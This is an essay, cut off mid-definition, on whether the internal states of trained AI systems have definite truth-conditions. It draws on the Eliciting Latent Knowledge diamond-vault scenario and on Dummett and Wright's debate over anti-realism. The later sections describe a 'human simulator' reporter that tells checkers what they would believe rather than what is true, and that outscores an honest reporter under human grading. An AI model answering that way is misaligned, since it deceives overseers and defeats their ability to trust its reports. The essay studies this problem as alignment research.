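# Determinate truth-conditions for the internal representations of learned AI systems

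## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network learns from examples, and as it learns it develops internal states that nobody designed. Researchers often describe these states as representing facts, such as the fact that a statement is true or that a black piece stands on a certain square of a board. If a state does represent a fact, it can be right or wrong, and its truth-condition is the way the world must be for it to be right. It is an open question whether a trained network's states have definite truth-conditions, and whether those conditions can concern matters that the people and instruments checking the network cannot check. Both questions belong partly to machine learning and partly to the philosophy of language.

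### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building designed to protect a diamond. An AI system operates the building's locks, sensors and other devices. It relies on a predictor, a network that takes in the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the system carries out those actions. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in such videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos they would approve.

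Some plans produce a good video but lose the diamond. A thief might swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the theft. Christiano and colleagues reason that a predictor that forecasts the video correctly in such a case must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its computation, since the tampering is why the camera shows a diamond.

Suppose researchers examine the predictor and find an internal state that, in every run checked so far, is active when the diamond is in the vault and inactive when it is not. This state could represent at least two things. If it has *world content*, it is true if and only if the diamond is in the vault. If it has *verdict content*, it is true if and only if the checkers would say that the diamond is in the vault. The two contents have the same truth-value in ordinary runs but differ when someone interferes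 with the camera.

| Situation | World content | Verdict content |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched, camera working | true | true |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | false | false |
| Diamond stolen, camera replaying old footage | false | true |

Checking whether the state is active in the bottom row would provide evidence about which reading is correct, but it would not settle the matter, because representations can be false. If the state is active while the camera replays old footage, the network is wrong on the world reading and right on the verdict reading. If the state is inactive, the reverse is true.

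Verdict content also depends on who the checkers are and what they can see. A second camera might change what they would say, even though the diamond has not moved. In what follows, the checkers are the people who judge the system's answers in training, and they see only the video and the list of actions.

The distinction between world content and verdict content is closely related to one in the original report, which compares two ways an added question-answering part, the "reporter", might work. It could give the answer that a human *should* believe, or the answer that a human *would* believe after watching the video. World content and verdict content apply the same contrast to the internal state that a reporter would have to read, rather than to the reporter itself.

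### Activations and probes

A neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. For each input, a unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers it receives from other units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, or vector, which can be too long for anyone to read by eye. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, puts the main internal channel of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, at somewhere over 10,000 units for each token of text (a word or a piece of one).

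A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information off a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the vector of activations *h* and computes the score *w · h + b*, where *w* is a vector with one adjustable number for each activation and *b* is a single adjustable number. It outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. To build a probe for the vault, researchers would run the predictor on many episodes in which they know where the diamond was, record *h* each time, and adjust *w* and *b* until the score separates the episodes with a diamond from those without. If the probe then does well on new episodes, the activations carry information about the diamond.

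Chalmers gives an example from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game, then trained probes that could tell from its activations alone whether there was a black tile on the square e4. This left open whether the network used that information, because activations correlate with many things and the network may not use most of them. So the researchers also changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one, and the network's moves changed to suit a white tile. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the pattern as a record of the board.

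Training a probe requires a correct label for each example. In Othello these labels can be read from the board, but in the vault they come from people checking the camera footage, so the runs in which the footage misleads them are either missing from the data or wrongly labelled. Feedback in training has the same gap, and a theorem shows exactly how much it leaves undetermined.

### Vehicle, content and truth-condition

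Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, use the word "feature" sometimes for a part of the model, such as a unit or a direction among the activations, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the philosophers' distinction between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that represents something, and the content is what it represents. In the vault example, the vehicle might be a pattern of activations along the direction *w*. Two researchers could agree on the exact values of that pattern but disagree about its content, with one taking it to be the diamond and the other the checkers' verdict.

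In machine learning, "representation" often means any pattern of activity between input and output. This report uses "internal representation" more narrowly, for a state inside a model that carries content and that the model uses. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several sciences use the concept of representation, has a neutral term, "internal state", for states that may or may not meet this standard.

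Some contents have no truth-condition. A state that stands for diamonds in general is neither true nor false, any more than the word "diamond" is. A whole proposition, such as *the diamond is in the vault*, can be true or false. A representation need not resemble a sentence to have a truth-condition. Chalmers points out that a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings can also be accurate or inaccurate, and that a philosopher can specify its content as the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be) in which the map is correct.

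We can make the two truth-conditions in the vault example exact by treating each as a set of worlds. Let *W* be the set of worlds in which the diamond is in the vault, and *V* the set in which the checkers would say that it is. The sets overlap heavily, but a world in which the diamond has been stolen and the camera doctored is in *V* and not in *W*. Two truth-conditions are rivals here only if some world satisfies one and not the other.

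A verifier is whoever or whatever judges a model's answers, during training or afterwards. Examples include the checkers at the vault, a software test, and a second model that grades the first.

### Four questions that run together

Someone who asks whether the predictor "really represents" the diamond may be asking any of these:

1. Does the internal state have content at all?
2. Is its content determinate, so that there is a fact about which of the rival truth-conditions it has?
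3. Does its truth-condition exceed what a verifier can check?
4. Could anybody find out which truth-condition it has?

A state can carry information without having content. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses them to distinguish mere covariation from representation, which requires a system that makes use of what the state is about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation. The state must carry information about some feature, meaning that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. The system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable behaviour that concerns the feature and stays reliable when circumstances change slightly. The state must also play a causal role in the mechanism that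 produces that behaviour. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but a traveller using it does nothing that concerns ink, so the map does not represent the ink.

If the vault state passes this test for the diamond, it might also pass for the checkers' verdict, since it carries information about both and the predicted video is relevant to both. Yetman deliberately stays neutral on what language models represent, so establishing that a state has content does not settle whether that content is determinate. The philosopher Jerry Fodor found a similar difficulty for minds, which he called the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren (2026) apply it to neural networks in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. A certain brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The state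 can be described as representing dogs and sometimes being wrong, or as representing dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and never being wrong, and the correlation alone fits both descriptions.

The last two questions on the list are easy to confuse because both are about what somebody can know, one about the fact represented and the other about the representation. A visitor outside a sealed vault understands what "the diamond is inside" means but has no way to check whether it is true. A guard standing next to the diamond can see that it is there but may not know what any state of the predictor represents.

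### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

When the evidence fits two truth-conditions equally well, there are two very different explanations. Suppose a warehouse clerk ticked several hundred crates in a ledger. Every ticked crate was both weighed and sealed, and every unticked crate was neither. The clerk is dead and left no notes, so the evidence doesn't settle whether a tick means that the crate was weighed or that it was sealed.

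If the clerk decided to record weighing but never told anyone, the ledger has a definite meaning that can't be recovered from the surviving evidence. This is underdetermination, where the available evidence does not settle the content, though there may be a fact about it. Now consider a clerk who weighed and sealed crates as a single routine and never thought of the two separately. Nothing in this clerk's intentions, habits or training bore on what to do with a crate that was weighed and left open. There may then be no fact about which of the two a tick means, and this lack of a fact is called indeterminacy.

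The page of ticks is the same in both stories. In the first, a lost diary might show what the ticks meant. In the second, there was no meaning for a diary to record. If the warehouse adopts a rule tomorrow, the rule will give future ticks a meaning, but it won't show that the old ticks already had one.

In computer memory, the string of bits 01000001 stands for the number 65 under one convention and the letter A under another, and nothing in the string favours either. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts such strings with the brain state of someone who sees a red square, which could not equally well be the experience of a green triangle. It hypothesises that the relations among a system's states can reduce the ambiguity without an outside interpreter.

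To decide which of the clerk's stories resembles a trained network, we need a view about what gives a state its content, which is the subject of metasemantics. Chalmers illustrates it with the plus sign. That "+" means addition is a claim in semantics, and a metasemantic explanation might be that it has this meaning because of how a community uses it. For internal states, the candidate sources of content include causal history, training and use.

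### Two ways to exceed verification

A truth-condition lies beyond a given verifier if that verifier cannot check it, although another might. For example, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, and independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checking programs by the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof fills 175,187 files, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) observes that no human could reasonably go through every step by hand. A program can therefore check that all the steps are valid, although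 no single human reader can.

A truth-condition is verification-transcendent if it could hold even though nobody could ever recognise that it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives the example "Julius Caesar's heart skipped a beat as he crossed the Rubicon." Perhaps it did, but no trace remains. Someone taking Caesar's pulse might have noticed at the time, though how much that possibility matters is disputed. Wright's *Truth Conditions and Criteria* (1976) describes the realist about meaning as someone whose concept of truth allows for conditions "beyond the reach of any actual or possible verification".

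The stolen diamond is a case of the weaker sort. People who have only the video cannot tell whether the diamond is still in the vault, but anyone who entered with a jeweller's loupe could. The story would give us a case like Caesar's heartbeat if the vault, the diamond and every record of them were later destroyed, and we then asked whether the diamond had been inside at midnight.

### What depends on the answer

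Christiano and colleagues want a reporter that answers questions honestly from what the predictor has already worked out. They picture it as a dictionary between the predictor's states and human concepts, which might contain rules such as "the diamond is present if node 38 of the predictor has the same value as node 187". They note that this works only if the nodes "actually represent the concepts the translator treats them as representing". Asking a model to report what it represents therefore presupposes that it represents something definite.

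Lie detection has the same presupposition. Williams and colleagues describe attempts to catch a model lying by finding belief-like states inside it and looking for mismatches between those states and its output. In one possible case, the diamond is gone, the camera is replaying old footage, the vault state is active, and the system answers "the diamond is in the vault". A detector that treats the state as a belief about the diamond finds no mismatch and classifies the answer as sincere. If the state has world content, this classification is correct, and the system has made an honest mistake. If it has verdict content, the detector has compared a statement about the diamond with a state about the checkers. If the content is indeterminate between the two, there is no fact about whether the answer matched the state.

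Christiano and colleagues think research can proceed without a theory of all this. They do not formally define what it is for a model to "know" something, and do not expect to have a definition until the problem is solved. Instead, they list informal signs that a model knows a fact, including that some feature of its computation correlates robustly with the fact, that this correlation helps the model do well in training, and that the same feature still improves its predictions on the disputed input. They leave the final decision to human judgment, and argue that this has been enough for the methods proposed so far, because those methods fail so plainly that nobody seriously doubts what the model knew.

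## Whether truth-conditions can outrun verification

If the vault state has world content, it can be true or false in cases that the people watching the footage would get wrong. The British philosopher Michael Dummett (1925–2011) argued for a limit on this kind of gap. He doubted that anything a person understands could have a truth-condition that nobody can recognise. He called the view he opposed realism and his alternative anti-realism. His arguments concern what human speakers can learn and what they can show they know.

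### What speakers can learn and what they can show

The acquisition argument starts from the way children pick up a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on metaphysical realism, tests it on the sentence "Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock". In steps, it runs:

1. A child learns what a sentence means from training in how other people use it.
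2. This training matches sentences to circumstances that both teacher and child can recognise.
3. Such training cannot give the child an idea of what it would be for a sentence to be true when nobody could recognise that it was.
4. So no speaker has learned a truth-condition of that kind.

If a sentence means only what its speakers have learned, no sentence has a verification-transcendent truth-condition. This acquisition argument depends mainly on step 3, which is a risky claim about psychology, since children regularly go beyond what anyone has taught them. Crispin Wright, who developed Dummett's position, did not rely on that claim in his 1976 paper. He remarked that one might induce an understanding of words biochemically, and that a philosopher should ask what the understanding consists in, however it was acquired. *Anti-Realism*, Slade's 1982 doctoral thesis defending Dummett, also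 treats the acquisition argument as secondary.

The manifestation argument is about what it is to understand a statement. Dummett wrote, of mathematics, that meaning cannot contain anything "lying solely in the mind of the individual who apprehends that meaning", and he extended the point to statements of every kind. Two people who agree completely about how to use a statement therefore agree about its meaning. He compared a statement to a chess piece, whose powers consist in its role in the game.

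Wright (1989), in *Misconstruals Made Manifest*, presents the argument as a tension between three attractive beliefs:

1. To understand a sentence is to have practical abilities that a speaker can display in public and that others can judge.
2. To understand a sentence is to know how things must be for it to be true.
3. A sentence can be true although nobody has access to any evidence that it is.

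Someone who can taste samples and say which are salty shows that they know what makes "This is salty" true. But if a sentence can be true undetectably, knowing its truth-condition includes knowing what it would be for it to be true undetectably. Speakers can display their abilities only in response to circumstances that somebody can recognise, and it is hard to see how such abilities could amount to knowledge of a circumstance that nobody can recognise. Wright thinks it obvious only that this is a good question, and allows that it may have a good answer. An anti-realist thinks it has none and still believes that understanding consists in public abilities. They must therefore either stop explaining understanding by truth-conditions or tie truth to available evidence.

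Alvarado (2006), in *Manifestation and Compositionality*, sets out a stricter version in order to criticise it. On this version, a speaker understands a sentence only if they are disposed to use it correctly, and correct use is possible only if someone can verify the sentence, so nobody understands an unverifiable sentence. This is more than an anti-realist should want to prove. People know what would count for or against the claim that Caesar's heart skipped a beat, and Wright (1976) grants that they understand it, because they can tell better uses of it from worse. He objects that they misdescribe their understanding when they picture it as a grasp of some inaccessible fact.

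The same paper contains an example that closely resembles the vault. Travellers study a tribe whose language they do not know and whose board game has the same moves as chess. Nobody plays on to checkmate. After making a move, a player may call a referee, who awards a win or a draw or tells them to continue. The referees award wins only for positions that the travellers' own experts agree are likely to lead to a chess win with best play. Wright considers three descriptions of the players' aim: a favourable verdict, a position from which best play wins, or a position that somebody can recognise as one from which best play wins. He sets the first aside because a player trying to win has to know which positions earn a favourable verdict. He prefers the third to the second because no observation could suggest that the players want to win whether or not anyone can tell, and he calls this difference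 "theoretical slack". Winning in this game stands for truth in a language, so he concludes that speakers aim at assertions whose warrant they can recognise.

The example shows that the travellers have no evidence for ascribing the stronger aim to the players, but not that the players lack it. That conclusion also requires assuming that a player's aims contain nothing beyond what observation could support. Without that assumption, the example is only a case of underdetermination, which is too weak to support Dummett's conclusion.

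### Familiar words in uncheckable sentences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the most persuasive realist reply may be compositionality, the principle that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. A speaker learns "Socrates", "sneezed" and "the night before" in ordinary settings and can combine them without access to that night. This answers both arguments, since training has to supply only the parts, and speakers display their grasp of the parts in many sentences that other people can check.

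The anti-realist Neil Tennant, whom Alvarado quotes, replied that if nobody can settle a sentence, at least one of its parts must be the reason. In arithmetic that part may be "all", applied to infinitely many numbers. Speakers can display their understanding of "all numbers" only by recognising proofs, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that proofs in any one suitable system leave some arithmetical sentences unsettled. The ability to recognise proofs therefore can't guarantee that every arithmetical sentence is determinately true or false. Alvarado answers that the realist claimed only that a sentence's parts fix its truth-condition, and that demanding a method for finding its truth-value as well assumes the anti-realist account of understanding.

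That seems right, but it leaves open what a grasp of "all" amounts to. In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, Dummett thought it most natural to say that people first understand the word for small collections they can survey, as when a mother tells a child that all his fingernails are dirty, and then extend it by analogy to large collections and finally to infinite ones. A realist could accept this as an account of how people acquire a transcendent concept. Wright had already objected that the analogy explains nothing unless we understand independently what it would be for a claim about an infinite collection to be true without our being able to recognise it. Without that understanding, we would only be carrying on as if we had it. He adds that there is a simpler explanation of why "all" is the same across these cases, which is that in each of them "all *F*s are *G*" lets us infer that any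 particular *F* is *G*.

This objection is much stronger for infinite collections than for Socrates. Verifying the sentence about his sneeze would not require an infinite search. We can't verify it because nobody can go back to 399 BC, so if any part of the sentence puts its truth-conditions beyond verification, it is the past tense.

Realists have an account of the past tense too. Suppose that at midnight on Monday a guard looks into the vault and says truly, "The diamond is here now." A year later, it will be true to say "The diamond was here at midnight on that Monday", even if a fire has since killed the guard and destroyed the vault and the records. Philosophers call this a truth-value link. Realists hold that anyone who understands the present tense and this link knows what makes a statement about the past true, whether or not any evidence survives.

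In "The Reality of the Past", Dummett found this reply circular. Anyone who uses the link between tenses to understand a statement about an inaccessible past must already grasp what it was for the present-tense statement to be true *then*, which is what they were supposed to be explaining. Training in the link teaches people when to exchange one tense for another, and an anti-realist can accept all of this.

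Much of this dispute is about whether a missed chance to check something counts as possible verification. In *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, Dummett observes that a mathematical procedure always remains available, while in ordinary experience the chance to check something soon passes. For example, a theatre attendant who sends yellow and green tickets to the same entrance may remember that a ticket was yellow or green without having noticed which. To allow for such cases, Dummett lets an argument about the world draw on observations that a suitably placed person *could have* made. By that standard, the sentence about Socrates sneezing is not verification-transcendent, because a friend at the bedside could have heard him. Slade is stricter and rejects realism about the past because nobody can travel there at will to check.

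### Whether use needs a description from outside

John McDowell attacked an earlier step in the manifestation argument. Dummett wanted a theory of meaning to describe what speakers do without taking for granted the concepts their words express. McDowell denied that such a description is possible or necessary. Anyone who knows English can hear a speaker say that Socrates sneezed, and "she said that Socrates sneezed" already describes her public use of words. He also argued that some kinds of circumstance, such as another person's pain, are sometimes open to view and sometimes hidden. A speaker who responds correctly to the instances open to view shows that she understands that kind of circumstance, including its hidden instances.

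Wright concedes that a speaker can manifest understanding only to an audience that already understands the statement. But he asks which feature of the speaker's use would show that audience that the statement has a transcendent truth-condition rather than one tied to evidence. Success in the cases we can check isn't enough, because the realist also credits the speaker with knowing what a hidden case would be. Insisting that hidden cases are of the same kind isn't enough either. Someone might similarly claim that a situation could be funny although no human being could ever find it so, because it resembles funny situations in some way that we can't perceive. Most of us would think this person had misunderstood the word "funny".

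The example may help the realist more than Wright intends. The same insistence about sneezes sounds sensible, and the way people use the two words explains the difference. They expect a sneeze to wake a sleeper or spread a cold whether or not anyone has formed a view about it, but they do not expect unnoticed funniness to do anything. Wright treats this wider explanatory role as a separate mark of realism, but it also looks like the sort of evidence from use that he says the realist must produce. In 1989 he admitted that he had become much less confident that nobody could produce such evidence.

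According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics, including Noam Chomsky and John Burgess, reject the argument as behaviourism, the reduction of mental life to outward behaviour. Dummett gave them grounds for this when he dismissed unconscious knowledge of grammar as "an explanatory hypothesis, not a systematisation of facts open to view". Other sciences use explanatory hypotheses, and linguistics should be able to as well. Wright's version is less open to the criticism, because the abilities he has in mind include judging uses as right or wrong and intentionally fitting one's words to the circumstances, which no strict behaviourist would mention. But Wright still denies that a hidden inner state can be part of what understanding is. The best reason for denying this is that if part of a word's meaning were hidden inside each speaker, nobody could know that they had understood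 anybody else.

### Why the anti-realist does not assert gaps

Bivalence is the principle that every statement is determinately true or false. Someone who ties truth to verification has no reason to accept it for statements that no method is sure to settle. If they follow Dummett's preferred model, intuitionist mathematics, they also can't say that those statements are neither true nor false.

Intuitionists equate mathematical truth with provability, and they prove not-*P* by showing that a proof of *P* is impossible. Suppose somebody claims that neither *P* nor not-*P* is true. To be entitled to say that *P* is not true, they must have shown that nobody can prove it. But showing this proves not-*P*, which contradicts their claim that not-*P* is not true. Intuitionists can decline to assert bivalence without contradicting themselves in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael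 Dummett (1925—2011)* accordingly describes the anti-realist as holding that there is "no guarantee" of a determinate truth-value. Slade's thesis describes some unverified statements about the past as neither true nor false, which this reasoning does not permit.

The anti-realist argument against asserting truth-value gaps doesn't carry over easily from mathematics to ordinary statements. In *Dummett and Revisionism*, Wright considers a rule that lets us deny a statement once our information shows that no investigation could ever support it. Applied to Dummett's example of Jones, who died without ever facing danger, the rule lets us conclude that Jones was not brave, which is plainly unwarranted. Wright adds that a four-minute warning of nuclear attack might entitle us to deny nearly everything still undecided, since there would be no time to investigate. Until anti-realists have a better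 account of "not" outside mathematics, their case against asserting gaps there is incomplete.

Wright also separates bivalence from transcendence. "He is bald" can have a truth-condition and still fail to be determinately true or false of a man with thinning hair. Likewise, the vault state might have no clear truth-value while a thief is halfway through the door with the diamond, but that would not be a reason to deny that the state has world content.

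### Fitch's paradox

Suppose that every truth is knowable, as an anti-realist of this kind seems to hold. In 1963 Frederic Fitch published a proof that every truth is then actually known. Write *Kp* for "somebody at some time knows that *p*", and follow the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002):

1. Suppose that some truth is never known: *p* and not-*Kp*.
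2. If every truth is knowable, somebody could know this whole conjunction.
3. That person would know *p*, and would also know that nobody ever knows *p*.
4. Whatever is known is true, so nobody ever knows *p*. This contradicts the claim that the person knows it.

So there are no unknown truths, and in classical logic it follows that every truth is known. Timothy Williamson pointed out that intuitionist logic does not allow the step from "no truth is unknown" to "every truth is known". But an intuitionist who accepts that every truth is knowable must still accept that if nobody ever knows *p*, then *p* is false. It is very hard to believe that Caesar's heartbeat was regular merely because nobody ever learns that it wasn't. The paradox is a good reason to suspect that Dummett's arguments have a faulty premise, though it does not show which premise is faulty.

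A version for limited verifiers is less controversial. Let *K* mean "the checkers know". If the thief has taken the diamond and the checkers never find out, then "the diamond is gone and the checkers never know it" is true. The same proof shows that the checkers cannot know this conjunction, though a guard inside the vault can. So for any verifier that misses at least one truth, there is a truth it cannot know, and an anti-realist can accept this.

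### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It says that all the zeros, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single line. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published an equivalent statement about whole numbers. Take any whole number *n* and add up its divisors. Let *H* be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The hypothesis is true if and only if, for every *n*, the sum of the divisors is at most

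*H* + *e*<sup>*H*</sup> ln *H*.

For *n* = 12 the divisors add up to 28, and the bound is about 28.32.

Checking the Riemann hypothesis's bound for any one number takes only a finite calculation. If the hypothesis were false, some number would break the bound, and someone who kept calculating long enough could find it. If it is true, checking numbers one by one will never prove it. Wright in 1976 had a category for statements whose truth does not seem to require that anyone could verify them, but which someone might still verify. His example was Fermat's last theorem, then unproved. The Riemann hypothesis was in the same position until November 2026, when, as Understanding AI reported, independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to verify the proof by Alpöge and Claude.

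The proof did not provide an example of transcendent truth, since a statement with a proof can be recognised as true. A realist will say that the hypothesis was already true in 1859. An anti-realist who equates truth with provability in principle can agree, because the proof was always there to be found. Only someone who equates truth with actually possessing a proof has to say that the hypothesis *became* true in November 2026. Nor does the proof show that every truth is recognisable. No event of this sort could settle the dispute, because establishing that a particular statement is true also shows that it is not transcendent.

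The two sides did differ over the sentence "the Riemann hypothesis is either true or false". In October 2026, a classical mathematician would have asserted it, but an intuitionist would not have, because they had neither a proof or disproof of the hypothesis nor a method sure to provide one. The intuitionist can assert it now, given a proof that meets intuitionist standards. Lean's main mathematical library uses classical logic freely, so the proof may need some conversion, but logicians know how to convert many classical proofs of statements of the form "every number passes this test".

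Mathematicians understood the hypothesis long before anybody could verify it. They tested it on particular cases and worked out its consequences. Anti-realists explain this understanding as an ability to recognise a proof if presented with one. But the proof that was eventually found was, as Techno-Science observed, too long for anyone to go through by hand. Mathematicians can instead check any step they choose and judge whether a program that checks all the steps is reliable.

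Slade argues that some new technologies change the procedures for settling a statement so much that an anti-realist must count them as changing its meaning. If machine checking were such a change, the proof would have settled a different statement from the one Riemann wrote down, which is very hard to believe. An anti-realist would do better to say that Lean applies the old standards of proof for longer than people can. But then the hypothesis got its meaning from standards that no human reader could apply to this proof unaided. So a truth-condition can apparently be definite enough for a later verifier to check even when the whole profession could not check it unaided.

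Proof checkers also have limits. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, a sentence that the system cannot prove. Wright (1994) calls it very natural to suppose that either this sentence or its negation must be true, and notes that Wittgenstein refused to allow any arithmetical truth beyond what a system can derive. But someone with good reason to think the system consistent can argue from outside it that the Gödel sentence is true, so the sentence is not verification-transcendent even though the system cannot prove it.

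### A trained model in place of the speaker

We can restate the acquisition argument with training in place of upbringing. A network gets its contents from training, the training signal reflects only what the checkers can recognise, and so no state of the network can have a truth-condition that goes beyond what they can recognise. This argument is much bolder than Dummett's, because it rules out any condition that the checkers can't recognise, while he ruled out only those that *nobody* could. But a learner can sometimes recognise things that its teacher can't. A child with sharp eyes can learn the word "heron" from a short-sighted parent, using birds on the near bank, and then correctly pick out a heron across the lake that the parent cannot see.

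The premise about the training signal is also false of the predictor in the vault, which learned to forecast video from a camera without any checker's opinion in between. The premise fits a question-answering part better, if people grade its answers. Even then, the compositional reply is available, because a network might learn about diamonds, doors and cameras separately in ordinary runs and combine what it learned in a run that nobody can check.

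If the manifestation argument is applied to a model, whatever the model grasps must show in its outputs. The predictor fits this badly, because Wright counts the ability to evaluate one's own and other people's uses as part of understanding a language, and the predictor only produces video and evaluates nothing. A chatbot that corrects its own statements and its users' is a closer match, but it may still lack what Wright takes to be the core of some concepts. A model trained only on text can reason about saltiness and explain it, but it can't taste anything, and Wright is strongly inclined to say that a person in that position would not really understand "salty".

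Even if both of Dummett's arguments are sound and apply to models, they do not favour verdict content over world content. Wright (1982), in *Anti-realist Semantics*, defines the suspect truth-conditions as those beyond "our range of possible awareness", and a diamond's location is well within that range, since anyone could go and look. In the tribe's game, Wright accepts the description in terms of a recognisable win, which corresponds to world content, and sets aside as uninformative the one in terms of the referee's verdict, which corresponds to verdict content. A predictor that tracked the checkers' verdicts would likewise have to track the things those verdicts depend on, which usually include the diamond.

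The most obvious difference between a network and a speaker is that researchers can look inside the network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anti-realists look for evidence in behaviour and not in the nervous system because all speakers must be able to observe meaning. Anyone with a copy of a network can record its activations, so they are as public as its output. Even people can register something without saying it. Most university students deny that "boats have wheels" follows from "all vehicles have wheels" and "boats are vehicles", although it does. Wim De Neys collected evidence that they still detect a conflict: their skin conductance rises, their eyes return to the premises, they take longer and are less confident, and a brain region associated with conflict becomes more active. This counts against the idea that speakers show everything they grasp in how they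 use language.

Grasping that a two-premise argument is valid does not give anyone a transcendent truth-condition, because the validity is easy to check. In a related experiment, four-month-old infants seem to represent a partly hidden object as continuing behind a barrier. The encyclopedia goes too far in taking this as evidence of "verification-transcendent" content in early life. An adult can walk round the barrier and look, so the experiment shows only that the infant cannot verify the hidden part.

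Access to a network's workings therefore lets researchers study more than its outward behaviour, but it does not answer Wright's question. A researcher who thinks some state represents a condition nobody could ever recognise still has to say which feature of the state shows this, and can study the state only in runs where somebody knows the facts. Conditions that only the original checkers cannot recognise are easier to investigate. Researchers could stage thefts in a test building, watch the vault directly, and compare the state with both the diamond's actual location and the checkers' verdict. They could also look for the structure the compositional reply depends on, in which the network uses the same components for the diamond's position whether or not the camera is working.

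It is unclear whether Dummett's arguments apply to thoughts. He took the contents of thoughts to derive from the meanings of words, and he based the demand for manifestation on the fact that people use words to communicate. Realists such as Jerry Fodor reverse the order and explain the meanings of words by the thoughts they express. Nobody uses a network's internal state to communicate, and the predictor works equally well if nobody understands that state. Without communication, the manifestation argument leaves only the advice not to ascribe more than the evidence could support. This advice is sound, but it can't show that there is no further fact about the state's content.

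The anti-realist has another argument that does not depend on communication, and Wright thinks it is probably the most powerful of all. An undetectably true statement would have to fit the facts even though nobody could ever confirm the fit, and Wright doubts that anything could make such a statement fit. His doubt comes from Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following, which Saul Kripke later turned into a sceptical argument about whether anything in a person's finite past fixes what they mean. If Wright's doubt is justified, it applies to a network's internal states as much as to words.

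## What feedback on checkable cases leaves open

Even if someone can answer Wright's doubt and the vault state does have world content, the people running the vault still have to find out what that state represents. They could attach a reporter to the predictor and train it on questions whose answers people already know, but this feedback cannot distinguish a reporter that passes on what the predictor represents from one that works out what people will think.

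### Two reporters with the same score

To simplify the problem, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show how the probabilities of some variables depend on the values of others. People have their own net, with different variables. Their net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

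The *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into human ones. When asked about the diamond, it searches the points in space for the diamond, then picks the human description that covers that point. The *human simulator* takes only the video and the list of actions from the predictor and calculates what a person who saw them would conclude.

Suppose people train a reporter on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about simple episodes. The checkers know the right answer every time, and the predictor always has the facts right. Later a more powerful system takes over the vault, and 100 new questions come up, 30 of which the checkers would misjudge.

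| Reporter | Training answers marked right (of 1,000) | Later answers that are true (of 100) | Later answers the checkers would mark right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 | 100 | 70 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 70 | 100 |

The direct translator and the human simulator get the same score in training, and any number of further questions of the same sort would leave them tied. If the checkers kept grading after training, they would give the human simulator full marks and penalise the direct translator for answering truthfully.

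Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. If the checkers had misjudged five of the 1,000 questions, it would still have scored 1,000, while the direct translator would have scored only 995. Christiano and colleagues think that people can keep such mistakes rare, for instance by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. They estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, the training could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. They worry more about the tie between the human simulator and the direct translator, which remains even when the data contain no mistakes.

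"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers harder training questions. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label the episodes, knowing what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but not one that reasons as well as any person could. That reporter would check for every software flaw people know how to look for, and would fail only when the tampering relies on something people don't understand at all, such as an unfamiliar effect in the camera's transistors. AI assistants could teach people about transistors, but a reporter could then simulate the better-informed people. Each improvement reduces the number of misjudged questions from 30, but training still gives no information about the ones that remain.

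### Truthful answers and honest answers

The direct translator answered all 100 later questions correctly only because the predictor was right about all of them. If the predictor had been wrong about four, the translator would have given four false answers while still accurately reporting what the predictor represented.

Causal influence diagrams make this difference exact. Such a diagram is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of node, decisions and utilities. Here, the agent is whatever system answers the questions, the decision is its answer, and the utility is the score it receives. Arrows into the decision show what the agent can see when it answers. Variables that the developers can see are *observable*, and the rest are *latent* for them. In the vault, the video is observable and the diamond's location is latent.

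The definitions use two diagrams, one for how the world works and one for how the agent models it. Suppose the question is about a variable *Y*, and let *s* be everything the agent sees.

- The answer *y* is **truthful** if and only if *Y* really has the value *y*.
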